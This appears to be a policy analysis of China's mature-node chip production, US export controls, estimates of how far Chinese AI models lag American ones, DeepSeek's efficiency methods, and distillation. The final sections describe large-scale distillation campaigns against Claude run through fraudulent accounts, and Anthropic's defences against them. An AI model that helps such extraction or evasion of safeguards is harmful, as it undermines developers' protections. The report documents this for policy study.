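An AI server contains many chips that do no AI calculations. An AI chip runs at roughly one volt and can draw 700 watts or more, so power chips have to deliver hundreds of amps to it at a steady voltage. Other chips control fans, read temperature sensors and pass data between components. Most of these use nodes of 28 nanometres and above, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November that AI-related demand for power, controller and specialised memory chips had grown faster than expected, according to Ma's *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

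A data centre can't run without these parts, and making them at home protects China against a future ban. But China could mostly buy them abroad. As long as high-bandwidth memory limits the number of finished AI chips, making more power chips won't add compute.

Mature factories may help more by giving Chinese toolmakers somewhere to practise. Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for certain heating steps on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, according to CSIS. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who put the overlap in technology between one node and the next at up to 80%. Taken literally, that leaves about 41% after the four steps from 28 to 7 nanometres (20, 14, 10 and 7):

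0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

The real figure surely differs a lot between machines. TrendForce's *China Semicon Equipment* (2026) finds that Chinese companies are taking customers from foreign rivals in cleaning, etching and deposition. But in lithography, the Shanghai company SMEE has done so only with i-line machines, which use light of a much longer wavelength than the DUV machines SMIC needs for AI chips. TrendForce considers the lack of close cooperation with advanced factories the main obstacle to better yields at advanced nodes. More practice at 28 nanometres can't fully replace that cooperation.

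Older chips also bring in money. SMIC's gross profit was $953 million in the third quarter, 82% more than a year earlier, and it spent $396 million on research in the first half of the year. The research projects it lists are all for products such as power, display, radio and microcontroller chips, and it mentions no node below 28 nanometres for any of them. SMIC is certainly developing more advanced processes too, but it has good reason not to disclose them to American regulators. Profits from car chips probably help to pay for advanced lines with poor yields.

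Factories for older chips may contribute most directly to advanced chipmaking through their machines. A 28-nanometre factory uses immersion DUV lithography for its finest layers, and SMIC uses the same type of machine to make 7-nanometre chips. Once a machine is in China, American officials have trouble finding out what it is making. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a letter in which members of Congress say that inspections need Chinese permission, can take months to arrange and happen under escort.

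The two kinds of company are also becoming less distinct. Hua Hong, China's second large foundry and a specialist in older nodes, completed its purchase of Huali Microelectronics in the third quarter, according to Feng (2026), in *Hua Hong Q3 profit jumps 147pc on AI-driven demand*. Huali is reportedly preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai.

### Why older nodes can't make competitive AI chips

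Published specifications for three well-known chips give a rough idea of the gap. Google made its first AI chip, the TPU v1, at 28 nanometres. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 uses a 12-nanometre process, which is an improved 16-nanometre one and fairly close to SMIC's 14-nanometre process. The H100's 4-nanometre process is an improved version of TSMC's 5-nanometre one. TPP puts their different number formats on one scale:

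| Chip | Node (nanometres) | TPP | TPP per square millimetre | TPP per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v1 | 28 | 736 | 2.2 | 9.8 |
| Nvidia V100 | 12 | 2,000 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 22.6 |

The H100 does about eight times as much arithmetic as the V100 per unit of silicon area, and 3.4 times as much per watt. The TPU v1 looks better per watt than the V100 because it was a much simpler chip. It could only run models that were already trained, calculated in whole numbers and had slow memory, so it couldn't be used to train language models.

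The node accounts for only part of the difference. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, 3.8 times the V100's 21 billion. The remaining factor of about two comes from faster clocks and better design, and a Chinese company could use some of those design improvements at 14 nanometres. Even with all of them, its chip would have a TPP of about 4,200, which is about a quarter of the H100's and less than an eighth of the B200's.

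### Linking and stacking older chips

China might try to compensate for older technology by using more chips. Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has argued that 14-nanometre logic with the right memory and design could approach the performance of Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce (2025). The newsletter Geopolitechs reports that he wants to use such chips to build a supercomputer that performs 10²¹ operations a second.

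With ordinary chips of the V100's kind, and assuming 16-bit operations, this would require:

10²¹ ÷ (125 × 10¹²) = 8 million chips

8 million × 300 watts = 2.4 gigawatts

About a million H100s could do the same work with 0.7 gigawatts. Memory is a harder problem for China than electricity. Each V100 has four stacks of HBM, so eight million V100s would need 32 million stacks, far more than the 13 million that Chinese companies bought in late 2024, although the V100 uses an older kind that is easier to make. A million H100s need only 5 million. Splitting one training run among eight times as many chips also means more traffic between them and more breakdowns.

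Wei proposes a way around the memory problem. He would use hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies directly, to put ordinary 18-nanometre memory on top of the logic. Data would then travel a very short distance through many connections, which saves time and energy. This could help a lot when a model generates answers, but much less with training. The design is hypothetical, and Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* found no evidence that it exists. American rules also treat factories that make 14-nanometre logic as advanced, so the logic is not really mature technology.

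Huawei's plan to stack logic dies, which it calls LogicFolding, starts from better technology. Huawei claims that it fits 55% more transistors into the same area than a flat design does, according to ActuIA's *Huawei Announces LogicFolding* (2026). Applied to SMIC's N+3 process, that would give:

113 million × 1.55 ≈ 175 million transistors per square millimetre

TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips has 224 million transistors per square millimeter without any stacking. Foreign companies can stack dies too, so Huawei would not be the only one to benefit. AMD has sold processors with stacked cache memory since 2021, though Intel's stacked Lakefield chip failed because of heat and cost, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026). Heat is a bigger problem for AI chips, which draw far more power than Intel's laptop chip.

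Stacking can therefore make SMIC's best chips more useful, and may make older ones good enough for some inference, but it does not make China's large capacity for producing older chips a substitute for advanced factories.

### Does the growth in older chips show that the controls worked?

China's share of mature chip capacity was rising steadily before 2022 and would probably have kept rising without the export controls. This weakens any claim by supporters that the controls confined China to less important technology. The United States does not treat the growth as a success either. In December 2025, its trade office found China's policies on older chips unreasonable and harmful to American industry, but set the initial tariff at 0% until June 2027 while it sought a deal.

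National production totals are equally poor evidence of the controls' effect. CSIS notes that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the controls only began in October of that year, so they can't have caused most of the fall. The later recovery doesn't show that the controls failed either, because the totals count a washing machine's microcontroller the same as an Ascend AI chip.

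The limits on China's advanced chip production are better evidence that the controls work than its growth in older chips. According to the House committee, China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale because it lacks EUV machines. This limit would exist even if SMIC had not expanded its 28-nanometre production.

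## Have chip shortages slowed Chinese AI models?

Since 2023, the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Chinese developers clearly have fewer chips than their American competitors, but the lag could also have other causes, and estimates of its size vary a good deal depending on who measures it.

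### Epoch AI's seven months

Epoch AI combines AI models' results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since early 2023, Epoch AI calculates how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than the best Chinese model released by that day. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

The longest lag followed OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. The lag then shrank unevenly, because this method adds a day to it every day until a better Chinese model comes out. In July 2025, an Alibaba model cut the lag to about four months. By mid-December, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3 from April, so the lag had grown again to about eight months. Measuring just after a big Chinese release therefore makes the lag look shorter than it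 usually is.

Epoch AI's scores for late 2025 suggest that Chinese progress stalled. Alibaba's July model scored 145.3, and the best models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released from September to December scored between 144.6 and 145.3. Meanwhile, the top American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so the Chinese models may have improved, but probably by much less than the American ones.

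The stall did not last. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap is a reasonable proxy for the gap between the two countries.

The average gap over those months was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so at the usual pace 8 points would take:

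8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months

The result differs from four months because American models improve in jumps. A Chinese model can be 8 points behind a model released last week and still match the one that led four months ago.

The rate at which frontier models improve nearly doubled in April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-month lag now means a gap of about 8 points instead of about 4. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant. A constant lag also means that Chinese models have been improving about twice as fast as before, during years when the export controls were getting tighter.

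### Government tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs Chinese models on its own servers and compares them with American ones. CAISI (2026) found in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method comes from school testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

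probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, using the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, and each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high.

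In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were only two months old. These results differ from CAISI's largely because of the choice of tests. In three mathematics contests, V4 Pro solved 96% to 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 96% to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's figure is probably more reliable, because developers can't easily prepare their models for unpublished problems and CAISI chose its tests before it knew the results.

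However, CAISI is not neutral, because it belongs to the department that writes the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI's chart showed the gap widening, while an independent ranking showed it staying roughly constant.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Z.ai's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. This is shorter than the eight-month lag found for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, but that may be partly because the tests differed. Abstract reasoning was one of five equally weighted domains in the DeepSeek evaluation, and V4 Pro scored 46% in it against 79% for GPT-5.5. The results for GLM-5.2 do not include that domain.

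Lags in hacking ability vary just as much. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found GLM-5.2 only four months behind on a set of narrow tasks, whereas open-weight models had been six to ten months behind in 2025. The gap looked larger on harder tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's July flagship, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

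### From third place to ninth

The gap between US and Chinese models looked smallest in July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on a mix of tests, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 60, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 57. The newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of China's lag to about three to five months, from a debated estimate of six to nine. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

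By September, new American models had pushed Kimi K3 to ninth place, according to *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026). In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware).

The gap to the top model grew from 3 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. After a change in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, less than the older Fable 5 had scored in July. Some of the widening may come from the new tests, including one that measures how often a model makes up facts. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November, so the gap probably widened.

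Other analysts report the gap as a percentage of the American score, which is harder to interpret because it depends mostly on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 2% behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics and 44% behind on PortBench. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a record low of about 3% in October. By the scores of late November, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28% behind.

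Estimates in months are easier to compare:

| Measured by | Published in 2026 | Models compared | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | May | Best open-weight and closed | 4 |
| CAISI, five domains | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, four domains | July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| UK AISI, hacking only | July | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September | Best open-weight and closed | 4.4 |
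| Epoch AI, hacking only | November | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

The last figure is from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, based its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Mozilla also found that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in less than a year. The November rankings suggest the opposite, so the trends probably reflect a few good months for open models more than they predict the future. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, which is another reason for caution.

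Overall, the lag was probably about six months in late 2026. It may have been two months shorter in July.

### Service limits and slower research

A chip shortage should show in how companies serve users before it shows in benchmark scores. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July, according to Hindustan Times. In October, it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, limited how much customers could use it, and apologised. Since mid-November, DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot, including the length of documents it accepts. People familiar with the matter said the company was moving compute to training.

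These limits show that both companies had more demand than they could serve, but not how much of the shortage came from export controls. A rush of new users can cause a shortage anywhere, and both companies have less money than OpenAI to spend on chips.

DeepSeek's choice also shows why a chip shortage may not delay a model. If DeepSeek takes chips away from users to keep a training run on schedule, the shortage hurts its customers but doesn't have to delay the release. A company that depends on revenue from its models can't do this indefinitely.

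The most direct evidence on research comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, who told the same reporters that the pace of research, especially in releasing new models, had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of compute. We would expect this if companies short of chips cut their trial runs first. The engineers are well placed to know, but they gave no figures, so the shortage could explain a tenth of the delay or most of it. They also have an obvious reason to blame missed deadlines on a lack of chips.

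DeepSeek tried and failed to train models on Chinese chips. These attempts probably took up some of the 16 months between the releases of V3 in December 2024 and V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek would have had less reason to make them if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips freely.

### What followed the November rule

Within about two weeks of the new limits on rented chips, several companies had announced or reportedly planned delays. Z.ai pushed back the release of GLM-5.5 because it had less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a lease on computing capacity in Indonesia and expects that the time between its releases could double.

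On 18 November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule could make a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said, according to The Straits Times. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Wu has also said that Alibaba's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years, and the company will increasingly have to train its Qwen models on its own chips, according to Hindustan Times.

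Only some of these reports describe things that have already happened. Moonshot lost compute when it lost its lease, though how much is unclear. Bankers have paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and at least two of Nvidia's server partners have suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. According to Bloomberg, the region now has spare computing capacity, which suggests that Chinese customers have left or that operators are afraid to serve them. Operators still have until February to get licences for existing rentals, so lenders and suppliers seem to have reacted well before the rule required them to.

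Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 is harder to classify, because nobody outside the company can check when the model would otherwise have come out, and developers also delay models for reasons other than chip shortages. In August, for example, Z.ai held back the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Moonshot's doubled interval and the warnings from Tencent and Alibaba are forecasts by companies with an interest in the outcome. The companies might exaggerate the damage to lower investors' expectations, or to persuade Beijing to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. A start-up could also play down the damage, because it will struggle to raise money if it admits it is falling behind. Lau and Wu had some reason to be careful because they were speaking to shareholders, but neither said how long the delays would be.

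Outside analysts expect a slowdown as well. Benjamin Ho of Maybank, a Malaysian bank, thinks releases will slow significantly in the coming months. Tom's Hardware suggests the lag could grow to nine months if American developers also prevent distillation. Nobody has measured either effect yet. The rule can't have caused Kimi K3.1 Pro's 18-point deficit in November, because Moonshot released the model a month before the rule existed.

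Large companies will probably suffer less than smaller ones. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are believed to hold large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek and other buyers face waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips, according to Ho, and start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax may have to rent compute from their larger rivals. These start-ups also need regular releases to attract investors, so delays caused by a chip shortage could soon leave them short of money.

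### Would the lag be shorter without the controls?

It is fairly clear that a shortage of compute has delayed Chinese developers somewhat, but much less clear how much of the six-month lag would disappear if the United States lifted its restrictions.

China was already behind when the controls began, so they did not create the lag, though they may have prolonged it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the first rules, and Chinese companies had nothing comparable. By Epoch AI's measure, the lag grew until May 2024, about seven months after Chinese companies lost legal access to Nvidia's A800 and H800, and has been shorter since. The lag could have shrunk even if the controls were slowing Chinese developers, because most had started late and had the easiest gains ahead of them, and the chips they bought in 2023 stayed useful for years.

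Epoch AI started its index in January 2023, so the index can't show how fast China was catching up before the controls. Even a longer series would be of limited use, because language models changed so much after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A company with unrestricted access to chips can also fall behind. The French developer Mistral can buy whatever Nvidia sells, yet its Medium 3 model from May 2025 scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek's R1, released four months earlier, scored 139.3. Mistral has far less money than the American leaders, and so do most Chinese start-ups. Z.ai's research budget would have been a small fraction of OpenAI's even if Z.ai could have bought any chip it wanted.

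Distilling American models may keep China's lag shorter than its own compute would allow. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times. Several Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October, a month before the rule on rentals. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the defences, the rule or a burst of American progress caused it.

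Chinese models' lag behind American ones could stay the same whether or not export controls are slowing Chinese companies. Suppose it stays at seven months from 2024 to 2027. If it would have been seven months without the controls, they had no effect on the lag. But if Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have cut it to two months, the controls preserved five months of the American lead.

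### Telling the two explanations apart

A better test is whether Chinese progress changes after the chip supply changes. This requires measuring how many points Chinese models gain in a year, since their lag behind American models also depends on how fast American models improve. If chips are the main limit, progress should speed up some months after Chinese companies get more of them and slow down after they lose them. If the controls do little, changes in supply should make no visible difference.

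The record so far loosely fits the first pattern. Chinese models' scores hardly moved in late 2025, then rose quickly in 2026, when several developers apparently had Blackwell chips despite the controls. This may suggest that Chinese models do better when restricted chips get through. But this is only one episode, and more distillation or better training methods could explain it equally well.

The November rule allows a stronger test, because it affects some companies more than others. Analysts consider Moonshot and Alibaba especially dependent on data centres abroad, while DeepSeek is training its next flagship on Huawei chips at home. If the rule matters, the dependent companies should slow down more than the others. As an invented example, suppose that a dependent company's progress falls from 14 points a year to 8, while a less dependent one's falls from 14 to 12. The estimated effect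 of the rule would be:

(8 − 14) − (12 − 14) = −4 points a year

The subtraction removes anything that affects both companies equally, such as stronger American defences against distillation. It would also remove part of the rule's own effect, because companies that lose rented chips will compete for domestic ones, so even a developer that never rented abroad may get fewer chips or pay more for them. The true loss would then be larger than 4 points. With only about eight leading developers, one unusually good or bad model could also change the result.

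DeepSeek is an imperfect comparison because training on Huawei chips may itself cause delays. The three companies with stockpiles of Nvidia chips would be better comparisons, but two of them also rent chips abroad, and the size of their stockpiles is uncertain.

The first useful results are unlikely before the middle of 2027, because existing rentals can continue until February and a flagship model takes months to train and test. If Moonshot and Alibaba lose most of their rented chips, find no replacements and still improve their models as fast as their rivals do, the case that the controls slow Chinese models will be much weaker. If Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong first, the results will be harder to interpret, although a sudden speedup at the companies that receive them would be evidence that a shortage of chips had slowed them.

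## Can better methods make up for less computing power?

Chip controls slow a Chinese developer only if a good model needs a lot of chips, and critics of the controls argue that it needs fewer all the time. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026), the London think tank Chatham House argued that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because developers can now improve models through more efficient algorithms, better designs and cheaper ways of running them. Its main example is DeepSeek, which had limited compute but released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* uses the same example to argue, more cautiously, that adaptation can offset a shortage of compute, so the controls can slow China but not stop it.

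Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. A week before its release, SemiAnalysis had described Chinese developers as too short of compute to reach the frontier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Afterwards the firm's founder, Dylan Patel, wrote that Moonshot's small, talented team had made up for much of the deficit. He also pointed out that Chinese companies could then still easily rent chips abroad.

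Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Whether they make up for a shortage of chips depends on whether a competitor with more chips can use the same methods.

### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes its methods, three of which account for much of the saving in computing power.

The first is a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary language model, every token passes through all the parameters. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small sub-networks, or experts, and each token passes through only eight of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, or 5.5%, on any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the operator has to keep all the experts in memory. At one byte per parameter, storing V3 takes at least nine of Nvidia's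 80-gigabyte H800s.

V3 also compresses its attention memory, the running record of each conversation. It stores a short list of numbers for each token and computes the full entries from that list when needed. This shrinks the record by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The same cut would shrink Llama 3 70B's 43-gigabyte record to about 3 gigabytes, so the same chips could serve many more people at once.

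Finally, DeepSeek did much of the training arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An H800 calculates twice as fast with them, and they take up half as much memory. But they also cause larger rounding errors, so DeepSeek kept the more sensitive calculations at higher precision.

DeepSeek's engineers also had chips exchange data while they were calculating, which was especially useful on the H800 because its links to other chips had been slowed.

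### What the $5.6 million covers

Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

About 96% of the GPU hours went to initial training, which lasted less than two months. Post-training took only 5,000 GPU hours, partly because V3 learned its reasoning from DeepSeek's own R1 models. The total excludes the cost of making those models, and DeepSeek states that it also excludes earlier research and trial runs. In the companies that Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on research compute. If V3's share was similar, the research compute behind it cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

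The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of the cluster. At $30,000 a chip, 2,048 H800s would have cost about $61 million. The published number is the cost of repeating one successful run, and a competitor starting from nothing would have to spend far more.

V3 is also weak evidence that a company can do without advanced American chips, because the H800 calculates as fast as the H100.

### The models of 2026

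DeepSeek's next flagship used more compute, not less. The arithmetic in a training run is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, which allows a comparison with V3:

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training arithmetic (V3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 1.0 |
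| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 552 billion | 8–16 billion | 45 trillion | Up to 1.3 |

V4-Pro needs much less computation and memory than the earlier V3.2 to process long documents. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a length of one million tokens, it uses 27% as much arithmetic per token and 10% as much attention memory.

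V4.1-Flash is the better example of efficient training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that before post-training, the model roughly matches V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. By the estimate above, training it took less than half as much arithmetic as training V4-Pro. Its attention memory takes 890 bytes per token, plus a small fixed record of the latest text, so the memory for a million-token conversation is less than a gigabyte. The comparison with V4-Pro comes from DeepSeek's own tests, which have overstated its models' abilities before. DeepSeek admits that V4.1-Flash trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

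Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes the use of experts further, with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts, of which it uses 16 at a time. Moonshot claims on its Kimi blog that K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2's did, but says K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 would fill the memory of 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips. Chinese developers are therefore reducing arithmetic with designs that need a lot of memory, and high-bandwidth memory is what Huawei has the most trouble getting.

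### When both sides have the method

A simple model separates the two inputs:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Suppose that an American developer has five units of physical compute and a Chinese developer has one, and that a new method triples efficiency.

| Who has the method | American developer | Chinese developer | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 5 times |
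| Only the Chinese developer | 5 × 1 = 5 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1.7 times |
| Both | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 5 times |

If the Chinese developer can keep the method to itself, most of its disadvantage disappears, but the ratio returns to five once both developers have it. Chinese companies seldom keep such methods secret for long. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish detailed reports and release their models' parameters, and Moonshot also released some of the software it uses to run K3.

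 The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists code for fast attention and for communication between experts among the releases.

American developers publish much less. Pilz, Heim and Brown note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 four years later. If the American developer in the example also had a secret method that doubled its efficiency, its advantage would grow to ten times, with 30 units against 3.

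Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less computing power, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given amount of computing power produces a better model, which also helps the developer with the most computing power. In the example, a second shared method that triples efficiency would give the Chinese developer 9 units, more than the 5 the American developer started with, but it would also give the American developer 45.

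The access effect makes DeepSeek-V3 look less exceptional. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the price. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million, and V3's final training run cost about an eighteenth of that roughly two years later. The GPT-4 and V3 figures may not cover the same expenses, but a large fall in cost over two years was already normal before V3.

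The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long a follower should take to catch up with an old level. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the leader's compute would match the leader's present model after:

9 × log₂(5) ≈ 21 months

Chinese models trail the leading models by about six or seven months. Shared methods alone could explain so short a lag only if the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every three months. That seems too fast, so other factors probably help Chinese developers. They keep adding chips, they can learn from the leaders' models, and the gap in compute for a single large training run may be less than fivefold.

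Leaders can also lose their advantage where performance has a ceiling. Once a model solves nearly every problem of a given kind, more compute hardly improves it, and followers catch up. This may be why DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests but was far behind on rewriting software. For many everyday uses, reaching the ceiling may matter more than having the most advanced model.

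### Distillation

A model that learns by trial and error may fail at a hard problem many times before it finds a good solution. A developer that distils a stronger model can request one answer and train on it directly, because the stronger model's developer has already used the computing power needed to find the solution.

Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models on a large scale in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of an even larger campaign, according to Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation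 Ecosystem* (2026).

These exchanges could not have replaced a model's initial training. At an assumed 10,000 tokens each, all 16 million would total 160 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the text DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. But a small amount of good material can matter a lot in post-training, as V3 suggests. Its post-training drew partly on R1's outputs and took 5,000 chip-hours. Anthropic argues that distillers still need advanced chips, so distillation is a reason to keep the export controls. The company has long supported those controls, but its point about chips is largely sound, because a distiller needs a strong base model, and most of V3's chip-hours went into making one.

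In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot credited K3's performance to original changes in the model's design. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, as The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* reports.

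The public evidence that K3 relied on distillation is mixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. A model could also learn to do this from Claude's answers on the public web. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the US claims and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain K3's results. However, K3 was much weaker at hacking and mathematics than at the tasks in popular benchmarks, which The Decoder considers a possible sign of distillation.

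Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, K3's success depended partly on restricted hardware and is weak evidence of how well better methods can replace it.

### What American companies and the government did

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing data on attempts to copy their models in April 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic then focused on hiding Claude's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, distillers value this text most because a student model can learn from it how to reach an answer.

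On 12 October, Anthropic said that distillers were extracting 90% to 99% less reasoning because of its new safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. The 90% to 99% figure comes from Anthropic's own tests, and the company does not know how long the defences will hold, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. Honest customers can also end up paying for blocked requests, because Anthropic has charged for some of them since September and its filters occasionally block legitimate ones.

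The U.S. government has mostly responded to distillation with accusations and threats. After Kratsios's statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that distillers could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by mid-October the administration had not added any Chinese developer to the list for distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it.

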